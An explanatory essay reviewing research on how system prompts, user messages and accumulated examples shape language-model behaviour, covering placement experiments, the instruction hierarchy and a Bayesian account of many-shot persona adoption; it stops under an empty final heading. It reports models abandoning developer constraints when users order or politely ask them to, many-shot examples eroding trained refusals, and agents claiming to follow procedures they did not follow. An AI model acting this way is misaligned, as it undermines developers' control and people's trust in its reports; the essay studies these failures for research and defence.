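# How persistent context and one-off prompts shape a language model's behaviour

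## What makes context persistent or transient

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each next token depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training that stay fixed while people use the model, and on the text in its context window. The same weights therefore produce different behaviour when that text changes. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, defines the context window as everything the model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself.

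A shop that wants a courteous assistant writes a description of one, and its software sends that description with every customer's question. The description is persistent context, which is text that the model receives for every answer, across turns and usually across conversations. A customer who asks a question, pastes in an example or argues for a refund supplies transient input, which enters at one point in one conversation. People tend to expect persistent context to set the assistant's character and transient input to affect little beyond the next reply. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first half of this expectation an "implicit assumption". Chatbot builders count on the system prompt, the developer's text at the start of a conversation, to govern behaviour until the conversation ends. The way a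 chat model receives its input gives that assumption rather little support.

### One sequence, sent again for every answer

A chat window looks like two parties talking, each with a memory of what came before. The model works on a single string. All models of this family, trained for chat or not, continue a sequence of tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a label for its source, and a template joins them into one sequence, with special tokens to mark the speakers. System messages usually come first, as Hugging Face notes. Li and colleagues write the input behind a model's i-th reply as

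[s, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ]

where s is the system prompt, the a's are the user's messages and the b's are the model's own earlier replies.

Programmers call the labels roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, lists five. A system message comes from OpenAI, a developer message from whoever built the application, a user message from the person typing, an assistant message from the model, and a tool message from a program the model has called, such as a web browser. Anthropic and most researchers use "system" for the application builder's text, so the system prompt in a research paper usually corresponds to a developer message in OpenAI's scheme.

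The model retains nothing between answers. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full history every time. A developer can therefore write replies the model never gave, label them with the assistant role, and have the model continue from them. Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still needs the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it again as input at each turn. Anthropic offers prompt caching, which cuts cost and delay by reusing earlier processing of the opening stretch of text. The cached text still takes up room in the context window and affects the answer.

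### A forty-turn conversation

Suppose the system prompt is 500 tokens long, each user message is 50 tokens and each reply is 250. When the model begins its n-th reply, the input contains 500 + 300(n − 1) + 50 tokens. At turn 3, the user mentions in passing that they just lost their job, and never brings it up again.

| Turn | Tokens in the input | System prompt's share | Share of the remark from turn 3 |
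|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 91% | – |
| 3 | 1,150 | 43% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3,250 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 40 | 12,250 | 4.1% | 0.4% |

Over the 40 turns of this conversation, the system prompt falls from 91% of the model's input to about 4%. The one-off remark from turn 3 also stays in the input, so by turn 40 it has been present for 38 answers, compared with 40 for the system prompt. From turn 3 onward, their shares of the input shrink by the same proportion. The two texts therefore differ little in how long they are present within this conversation. They differ in the next one, which begins with the system prompt back at 91% of the input and the remark gone.

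A passage's share of the tokens doesn't measure its influence on the model. In the sample session of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, instructions, notes and lists of tools fill 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user's request to fix a login bug adds only 45, about half a per cent of the total, yet it determines what the agent does for most of the session. Models weigh earlier text unequally, through a mechanism called attention, and Li and colleagues found that attention to the system prompt fell from turn to turn. The token count is therefore a reason to suspect that a system prompt's influence weakens, but not proof that it does.

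The remark can also disappear before the conversation ends. At 300 tokens a turn, an ordinary chat would need more than 3,000 turns to fill the million-token window of Anthropic's current models, but an agent that reads whole files fills it much sooner, and a product may cut text before the window is full. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows what the model can process, OpenAI keeps the newest and most relevant text and cuts the rest, possibly without the user knowing. Chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest text first. Another method, compaction, replaces the earlier conversation with a summary.

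Compaction replaces the message history with a summary, and whether a text survives depends on how it was loaded. In Claude Code, the system prompt stays unchanged because it isn't part of the message history. The software reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk. A rule that loaded only because the agent opened a matching file is summarized with the rest of the history, and it reloads only when the agent opens such a file again. Anthropic therefore advises developers to move any rule that must survive compaction into the project's main file.

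### Four senses of "persistent"

The word covers at least four properties, and a text can have any of them without the others.

The simplest property is staying in the context, which means the text is in the context window when the model answers. The remark about the job stays there for the rest of its conversation, and a system prompt is there in every conversation.

A message's authority depends on its role. OpenAI ranks its own rules and system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Assistant messages, tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. Authority is separate from duration, though people easily confuse them because the usual system prompt has high authority and lasts for the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation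 system messages and tool changes* describes a feature that lets a developer add a system message partway through a conversation and have it removed from the model's input as soon as the next user message arrives. Until then, it outranks anything the user has written. In contrast, a web page that the agent fetched at turn 2 remains in context for the rest of the conversation but has no authority.

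Models learn to follow this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that directly follows a tool result. They learned in training to distrust instructions in tool output, and they can mistake a genuine system message right after it for a forged one.

Repetition means that the context window contains several copies of a text, or several texts that make the same point, at once. It differs from rereading, in which the model processes the same copy again at every turn. A reminder that software inserts every few turns is repetition, and so are fifty examples that all make the same point. Repetition also puts some copies near the end of the sequence, close to the current question, whereas a system prompt at the start of a long conversation is far from it.

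Training into the weights is the most durable of the four. A company can write down the character and principles it wants in a model, in a document often called a constitution, and adjust the weights to bring the model's behaviour closer to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as something to "train toward" and test models against, but acknowledges that production models do not yet fully match it. The behaviour that training does instil needs no text in the context window, so a long conversation cannot push it out.

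The usual conditioning texts fall out as follows.

| Text | In the context | Authority | Copies | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | At every answer, in every conversation of the application | The developer's | One, unless the developer adds reminders | No |
| Persona instruction ("you are a gruff sea captain") | As long as the message that carries it | That of the message that carries it | Usually one | Only if someone trains the persona in |
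| A user's standing instruction | From its turn until software cuts or summarises it | The user's | One | No |
| Memory entry, a note saved from an earlier conversation | Loaded again in later conversations | Depends on where the product inserts it | One per conversation | No |
| Single example | From its turn until software cuts or summarises it | The user's; none if it poses as a reply of the model | One | No |
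| Constitution | Only if a developer also uses it as a prompt | The developer's, when used as a prompt | One, when used as a prompt | Yes, when training uses it |

A standing instruction is hard to classify because it arrives like any transient input, but the user means it to last. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) defines it as an instruction that stays active across turns, is separable from the current task, can be satisfied at every turn, and binds until the user changes or withdraws it. "Find a Spanish restaurant" expires once it is answered, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a standing instruction. Both sentences stay in the transcript equally long, so the model has to infer from their meaning which one still applies. A model may also fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context window, since Zhu and Yuan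 found models that could restate a rule while breaking it.

### One answer or the whole landscape

A model can learn a task from examples in its context window, as well as follow instructions there. For example, a prompt might contain a dozen sentences from financial news, each labelled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", but with the labels swapped around. Given enough such examples, a capable model labels the next sentence by the swapped scheme, even though the prompt never states the scheme and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, to distinguish it from training, which changes the weights.

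Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, who used this swapped-label task among others, treat the process as inference about hidden "concepts", such as a labelling scheme or a personality. In their notation x is the whole context, y the output and c a concept:

p(y | x) ∝ ∫ p(y | c) p(x | c) p(c) dc

Here p(c) is how strongly the model leans towards a concept before it reads anything, p(x | c) is how well the context fits that concept, and p(y | c) is how the model behaves if the concept holds. Each example counts as a piece of evidence. For one concept c against its opposite c′, the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale:

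log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Neither formula has a separate term for persistence. If a sentence affects the model more as a system prompt than as a user's remark, the difference has to come from p(x | c), which reflects what the model learned in training about text in that role and position. The theory describes behaviour and was tested on models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It is useful here because it puts both kinds of text on one scale.

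To compare them, we can split the context into s, the text held fixed, such as a persona description, and x, the input that varies. The behavioural landscape under s is the distribution of responses p(y | x, s) over a wide range of inputs x. It shows how likely each kind of response is to each kind of input, and therefore which behaviours the model tends to fall back on. Bigelow and colleagues sampled part of this landscape by using 1,000 questions for each personality trait, of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", and recording the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" and to "No". Each context gives 1,000 numbers per trait, which can be compared with those from another context.

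A simple measure of the change from a neutral context s₀ to s is the average distance between the two sets of distributions:

Δ(s) = average over x of ½ Σ_y |p(y | x, s) − p(y | x, s₀)|

For yes-or-no questions, Δ is how far the probability of "Yes" moves on average. Suppose a user's correction raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.95 on one question and leaves the other 999 unchanged. The model's answer to that question flips, but Δ is only 0.0009. Now suppose a persona description raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 on all 1,000 questions. Δ is 0.3, yet "No" is still the likelier answer to every question, so someone who looked only at the likelier answer would report no effect.

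Whether context is persistent or transient does not by itself determine how broadly it affects a model's answers. A system prompt may contain a single fact about opening hours, which is relevant to few questions. A user's remark at turn 3 becomes part of the context for every later question in that conversation, and it can shift the answers to all of them. Experiments have to test whether it does. For any conditioning text, they need to measure the size of the effect, as a shift in probabilities against a suitable neutral context. They also need to measure how long the effect lasts as other text accumulates, whether it outlives the conversation, and how far it spreads to inputs unrelated to the text.

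## Experiments that move the same text between the system prompt and the user message

If a system prompt and a user message affect a model differently, the cause could be their wording, role or position in the input. An experimenter can rule out wording by putting the same text in the system prompt for some runs and in the user message for others, then comparing the replies.

These experiments measure different things depending on whether the instructions conflict. Suppose a bakery's assistant has to answer in fewer than 50 words. In a test without conflict, the rule is in either the system prompt or the user message, and nothing else in the input contradicts it. The model should follow the rule in both cases, because the developer and the user are both entitled to set it. A difference in compliance therefore measures the effect of position, meaning how well the model picks up and applies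 an instruction from each part of its input. In a test with conflict, the system prompt requires fewer than 50 words and the user asks for at least 300. The share of replies that obey the system prompt then measures how much authority the model gives it. A model could follow the rule equally well from either place in the first test and still follow the user every time in the second.

A conflict test also needs baselines. If a model rarely manages to write 300 words, its short replies are weak evidence of whose instruction it follows. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) therefore tests four conditions: the system instruction alone, the user instruction alone, the two in conflict, and both conflicting sentences together in one user message. In the last condition, both instructions have the same role, so the result shows which one the model prefers for its content. *Training LLMs to Enforce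 Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a control that presents the same conflict as plain text without role markers. If a model does as well on the plain text, the markers contribute nothing to its performance.

### Up to 160 rules in either place

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison without conflicting instructions. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a first word, a closing sentence, a number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The same block of rules went either in the system prompt or, with the system prompt left empty, in the user message before the essay task. The rules came before the task in both cases, so the order of the text hardly changed and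 the main difference was the role label. A program checked every rule in 4,800 essays.

| Model | Perfect essays, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules | Change in share of rules kept at 160 when the block moves to the user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | +5.1 points |
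| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | −8.7 points |

Placement made a difference in four of the five models, but the direction varied and was opposite for the two Qwen models. Eliav also fitted a curve to each model's decline to estimate the number of rules at which compliance starts to drop steeply. For Gemini Flash, that point fell from about 82 rules in the system prompt to about 46 in the user message. For Claude Haiku, it rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

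I would not lean on the smaller differences.

At 160 rules, each model wrote only 80 essays per placement. The comparison counts rule checks, 160 per essay, and checks from the same essay tend to succeed or fail together, so Qwen 27B's 1.8-point drop could easily be noise. Gemini Flash's larger drop includes responses that contained no essay, only a fragment of the model's own rule checking, which happened often when the rules came as prose or as a table.

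The number of rules mattered far more than their placement. With 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them, whether they were in the system prompt or the user message. This is partly because a model that follows each rule independently with probability p will follow all N with probability p^N. At p = 0.95, that gives 60% perfect essays with 10 rules, 36% with 20, 13% with 40 and under 2% with 80, which is close to Qwen 27B's results. A model can therefore score zero while following most of its rules. Claude Sonnet 5's scores fell faster than a constant p would predict. They imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules but 96.5% with 40, even though the added word rules were easier than the five fixed ones. Adding rules seems to have made the model less likely to follow each one.

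Models reach this limit with far fewer rules in the system prompt when the rules are conditional. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring specific text when the user wrote a certain message. Pass rates for models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 approached zero as the number of rules grew, even without conflicting instructions or a long conversation. The real system prompts in their collection contained 5.1 such rules on average. The researchers also moved the constraints of an existing instruction-following test from the user message to the system prompt, and found that models that followed them well in the user message didn't always do so in the system prompt.

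The order of constraints in a list also affects how reliably models follow them. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), most models did better with constraints at the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. Nearly all models performed worse with more than 15 constraints.

### Speech, agents and descriptions of the user

Placement has larger effects on other tasks, again in both directions. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested models that reply in speech. When the instruction to sound sad moved from the user message to the system message, compliance in the first reply fell by roughly 30% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for Step-Audio 2 mini. Instructions about speaking speed had almost no effect when placed in the system message. These models had apparently not learned to apply system text to their voices.

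*SCOPE* (2025) describes software that writes guidelines for a text-based agent and adds them to its prompts. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps, the agent solved 32.7% without guidelines, 41.2% with them in the user prompt and 46.1% with them in the system prompt. However, it made fewer errors with the guidelines in the user prompt (1,000) than in the system prompt (1,461). The paper's explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that the agent followed guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped early, while guidelines in the system prompt left it room to explore. On that explanation, an agent can comply more closely and still solve fewer questions. If the test used GAIA's 165 public questions, as the percentages suggest, the difference in accuracy between the two placements is only eight questions.

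Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied instructions about how to do a task. The typical task was to check 50 files by opening each one individually, although a tool for reading them in one batch was available. Shin scored the models from the log of their tool calls because what they said often didn't match what they did. With a plain request, models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of sessions but followed it in none of 60. A further experiment of 192 sessions put the same instruction in the system prompt, in the user message or in the description of a tool, or repeated it. Compliance ranged from 26% for the tool description to 65% for repetition. Repetition changes the number of copies as well as the place, so that range overstates the effect of place alone.

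Position explained 8.9% of the variance in compliance, and the content of the instruction explained 35.8%, about four times as much. The two figures come from different experiments. The content experiment compared a bare request with versions that mentioned a senior auditor, a deadline or an explicit ban on batch reading. All six models scored 0% with the bare request, and the other versions averaged between about 60% and 75%. A share of variance depends on which conditions the experimenter includes, and including one at zero raises the share explained by content. Shin's result shows that these changes of wording mattered more than these changes of position, but the factor of four won't carry over to other instructions.

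Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested information about the user instead of rules. They told six models, in either the system prompt or the user message, that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, then had the models describe all 50 groups to that user. A classifier scored how negative each description was. For each described group, the researchers measured the gap between its most and least negative scores across the different user groups, then averaged these gaps. The average was larger with the system prompt in five of the six models, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, it was 0.003 smaller.

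For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accused centrists of preserving inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist. When that information was in the user message instead, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on both left and right.

However, the wording also differed between the two positions. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the group, while the system prompt named the group and told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction encourages slanted answers wherever it is placed, and some models even answered as members of the group. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of the extra instruction.

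The same problem affects their second experiment, in which the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For four cases without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

In one scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user message did. Only one of the six pairs changed order, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit descriptions moved rankings further from the baseline when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user message. When the descriptions only implied the group through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further with the user message.

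### The instruction hierarchy

None of these experiments tests whether a system prompt outranks a user, because the two never conflict. Developers need an answer, since a customer may try to talk an assistant out of its rules. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect a ranking of message sources, which they called an instruction hierarchy. According to Mu and colleagues, Wallace's team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the ranking lets researchers treat attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in web pages as one kind of failure, in which lower-ranked text overrides higher-ranked text.

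*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a precise definition. Let I be the set of instructions in the context and ℓ(i) the privilege level of the message that contains instruction i. The active instructions are those that no conflicting instruction of higher privilege overrides:

A = { i ∈ I : no j ∈ I with ℓ(j) > ℓ(i) conflicts with i }

A model must identify the instructions, determine which still apply, and then write a reply that satisfies them. The bakery's assistant could fail by overlooking the 50-word limit, by giving priority to the user's request for 300 words, or by prioritising the limit correctly but still writing 80 words. A compliance rate alone does not distinguish these failures.

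Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, ran the conflict test on six models from around 2024. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English versus French, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. They tested each pair both ways, with one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message with the task. The models followed a constraint given alone 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the one in the system message in an average of only 9.6% of replies for Qwen-7B, 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Adding a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's rate on simple prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%.

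Some replies satisfied neither constraint. To set them aside, Geng and colleagues divided the replies that obeyed only the system constraint, R₁, by all replies that obeyed exactly one:

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

A model that ignored roles would score 50%, because each constraint appears in the system message half the time. Qwen-7B scored 14.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and GPT-4o mini 47.5%. The first two therefore favoured the user's constraint. This may be because of the user's role, or because the user's constraint came later and was next to the task.

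The 50% mark also matters for judging Geng and colleagues' best-known claim, that social cues influence models more than message roles do. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to a *Nature* article and a blog, or to a majority and a minority of experts. Priority adherence rose in every case. For Qwen-7B it reached 54.0% with the CEO and 65.8% with the majority, and for GPT-4o mini 70.0% and 77.8%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 32.4% with the CEO, so it sided with the intern about twice as often. It passed 50% only with the majority of experts, at 62.0%. Expert consensus seems to sway all three models, but the evidence that rank does is much weaker. Part of the apparent rise comes from putting both constraints in the same message, which removes the user message's advantage.

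Models seldom mentioned the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 12.0% of replies and GPT-4o mini in 2.2%. Replies that mentioned it almost never followed the user's constraint, and about half satisfied neither constraint, so noticing a conflict was evidently not enough to resolve it.

Mu and colleagues also wrote 239 tests based on real assistants, which are less artificial than formatting rules. Some of these tests contain conflicting instructions. In one, the system prompt restricts an assistant to sales emails, and the user requests an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained its purpose, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Fine-tuning on realistic examples improved performance considerably, but Mu and colleagues still judged the available methods insufficient.

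### Newer models under conflict

More recent models differ greatly in how well they keep to the system prompt. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested 16 models that accept images. Each system message imposed a constraint on the answer to a question about a picture, such as a persona or a list of objects' coordinates. Each of the 2,258 items had one version with a compatible user message and another in which the user told the model to ignore the constraint. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the system prompt's authority from the difficulty of the constraint.

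| Model | System constraint kept, compatible user message | Kept, conflicting user message | Share of compliance that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 67.3% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34.8% | 19.1% | 55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.1% | 17.3% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% | 14% |

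GPT-5.4's remaining failures have almost nothing to do with the user's challenge, because it missed about one constraint in six whether or not the user objected. On the same test, GPT-4o lost over two fifths of its compliance when the user objected, so OpenAI's models have improved substantially. The improvement since *Control Illusion* is harder to measure, because the user messages in that paper contradicted the system message without mentioning it. Yeo and Kim's messages openly challenged the rule, which may be easier for a trained model to recognise.

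The Qwen models show most clearly why position and authority need separate tests. As their size increases from 2 to 32 billion parameters, they follow the system message better when the user's message is compatible with it and worse when the two conflict. Yeo and Kim suggest that the larger models are better at following users' instructions, including instructions to disregard the developer. Qwen3-VL-32B would rank above GPT-4o in a test without conflict, but it ranks far below GPT-4o when there is one.

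A polite excuse can be enough to make these models break a constraint. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 55.1% of constraints when the user's message was compatible with them, 25.5% when the user gave a polite personal excuse and 17.3% when the user directly ordered it to ignore the rule. Extra reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. On a score that combined compliance with correct answers, it tended to help the GPT-5.4 models but often hurt the Claude models, especially when instructions conflicted.

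Another language model, GPT-5-Mini, scored these replies, whereas programs checked the constraints in the experiments by Eliav and by Geng and colleagues. A language model used as a judge can share the weakness under study. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models choosing between two replies often preferred the one that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On items built around this conflict, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. Yeo and Kim's judge had an easier task, because it scored each reply against a stated constraint, and they rescored nine models with two other judges as a check. Judge error is unlikely to explain the wide gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, but the difference of a few points between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 could depend on the judge.

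### Why one turn cannot show duration

The conflict tests by Geng and colleagues and by Yeo and Kim were limited to a single turn, with the system prompt and user message next to each other in a short input. Their results correspond to the first turn of the forty-turn conversation described earlier and don't show what would happen by the fortieth. A model that initially follows the system prompt over a user's objection may stop doing so as the conversation lengthens, and one that follows the user's instruction instead may drop it by the next question.

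An experiment needs at least two turns to show whether an instruction's effect lasts. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) includes a setting in which the user contradicts the system prompt only in the first message, and tests whether the model follows the system prompt again in its second reply. If it does, the user's instruction had a temporary effect; if not, an instruction given once has overridden one that the developer supplies for every reply. Measuring duration properly requires tracking compliance over many turns for each placement, because compliance may start at the same level for both placements but decline at different rates.

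## How behaviour changes as examples accumulate in the context

One worked example in a user's message may barely affect a model's character, but a hundred examples of the same behaviour can replace that character for the rest of the conversation, even though none of them has the authority of a system prompt. Researchers call each example a "shot" and describe prompts with dozens to hundreds of them as "many-shot".

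Bigelow and colleagues used the yes-or-no questions introduced earlier to measure how a model's behaviour changes as examples accumulate. They took five personas from an existing collection: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Half of each persona's 1,000 questions call for "Yes" and half for "No", so a model can't match the persona by agreeing with everything. They wrote up to 128 of these questions into the conversation as earlier exchanges, each with the persona's answer in the assistant role, then asked a new one. For each number of examples, they drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability the model gave to the persona's answer.

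The main models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, started with a low probability of answering in character. The first few examples changed this little, but with more examples the probability rose quickly through 50% and then levelled off close to 100%. Narcissism took more examples than the other personas. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, followed the same course but began to match the personas after only a few examples.

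### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Bigelow and colleagues explain this curve with the log-odds formula given earlier. Here the two concepts are the persona, c, and everything else, c′. L, the log-odds of c against c′, is the sum of a starting point and the evidence from the examples.

The probability of the persona's answer follows from the log-odds through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

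Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4 to 1.8% and +4 to 98.2%. (One equation in the paper prints an extra minus sign before the log-odds, which would make the persona rarer with every example. The form above is the one that fits the rest of the derivation.)

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a concept loses credibility in proportion to the number of answers that don't fit it. All N example answers in the context fit the persona, so they all fit c and none fit c′. The evidence for c should therefore grow linearly with N.

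Real models don't behave that way. Earlier work on long prompts had found that the n-th example surprises a model less than the ones before it, and that the surprise falls as a power of n. Bigelow and colleagues build this in by letting the n-th example add A/n^α to the log-odds, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions of N examples, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

∫₀ᴺ A n^(−α) dn = [A / (1 − α)] N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

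When α = 0, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, N. When α = 0.5, it grows as the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. An ideal Bayesian reasoner choosing between two fixed concepts would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first, so α measures how far the language model departs from that ideal.

The paper's other variable is activation steering, in which an experimenter changes behaviour by adding a chosen direction to the model's internal state while it runs. To find the direction, Bigelow and colleagues recorded the internal state at one layer of the network for answers that matched the persona and for answers that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added m times this direction d to the state, with a negative m to push the model away from the persona.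 Suppose that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the internal state v, so that L = w·v + constant. Replacing v by v + m·d then adds m(w·d) to the log-odds. That amount is the same whatever the context contains. Writing a for w·d and b for the starting log-odds gives the full formula:

L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The persona's answer becomes the likelier one when L passes zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

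N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The assumption about steering holds only over a limited range. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for steering strengths (m) between −3 and 3 with psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 with the two nihilist personas. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards 50–50, even after many examples.

### A worked example

With α = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and no steering, N* is (4/0.8)² = 25 when b = −4 and (6/0.8)² ≈ 56 when b = −6. These values make the arithmetic easy and don't come from a fitted model.

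| Examples in the context | Probability of the persona's answer, b = −4 | b = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 17% | 3% |
| 16 | 31% | 6% |
| 25 | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 69% | 23% |
| 64 | 92% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 88% |
| 128 | 99% | 95% |

With no examples, the two columns differ by less than two percentage points, so an evaluator who tested both models on the question alone would probably call them equally safe. After 36 examples, the columns differ by 46 points. A difference in starting disposition that barely shows in a short test can therefore become large later in the conversation, then shrink again once both models have adopted the persona.

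The rise in probability looks abrupt because plots of many-shot experiments usually put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where the curve resembles a step. In the b = −4 column, the probability rises by about two percentage points per example from the 4th to the 36th, with no jump at any single example. If the model starts out more resistant (a lower b), the rise comes later but looks steeper on the logarithmic scale. With b = −4, the probability goes from 10% to 90% between about 5 and 60 examples, a twelvefold increase in their number. With b = −6, it does so between about 23 and 105 examples, less than a fivefold increase.

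Steering also moves the crossover. If a = 1, then m = 1 lowers it from 25 examples to 14, and m = −1 raises it to 39. The rise is larger than the drop, even though steering is equally strong in both directions, because each later example adds less.

### How far to trust the formula

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona in each language model. Each fit used 725 averages, one for every pairing of 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths. To check the fits, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the behaviour there from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and for crossover points it was 0.97. Qwen's crossover points were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.91.

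These are strong results, but the test is narrower than "held-out data" suggests. The researchers fitted the formula using every example count, so they didn't test whether it could predict the effect of 100 examples from that of the first ten. They also picked personas whose behaviours they expected to start out rare and become nearly universal within 128 examples, which favours an S-shaped curve. For traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation dropped to 0.87. The theory covers only a concept and its opposite, although it also did well (0.96) on the task with three swapped sentiment labels, which needed substantially more examples.

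Averaging also hides differences between sequences. An average of 50% at 25 examples could mean that the model is near 50% on every question, or that half of the 100 sequences have already changed its behaviour completely and the other half have barely changed it. The formula describes the average in both cases, so N* poorly predicts when the model's behaviour will change in a particular conversation.

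In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model's behaviour with few examples predicts its behaviour with many. They trained small models on artificial text, fitted several curves to the first 5% of the points, and predicted the other 95%. Their Bayesian curve had the smallest error, 0.049 on a normalised scale, against 0.062 to 0.114 for three non-Bayesian curves. This advantage disappeared on seven real models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, where the curves were fitted to most of the range. The Bayesian curve's average error there was 0.163, against 0.160 to 0.168 for the others.

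In Arora and colleagues' formula, the log-odds grow linearly with the number of examples, without the discount that Bigelow and colleagues add. Two formulas that differ in how evidence accumulates can both fit well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism behind either. Arora and colleagues conclude that language models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they do not claim that the models are Bayesian.

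Their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with and without chat training illustrates b. On unsafe behaviours, the chat-trained version started from lower odds, but its estimated belief in the behaviour still approached the maximum as examples accumulated, much like that of the version without chat training. The training seems to have lowered the starting point without removing the model's ability to pick up the behaviour from examples. Many examples can therefore weaken refusals learned in training, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) that a single safety example placed late in the context can restore them.

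The formula does not account for this recovery. It counts examples without regard to their order, so it predicts that one contrary example will cancel about one of the others.

### When more examples have less effect

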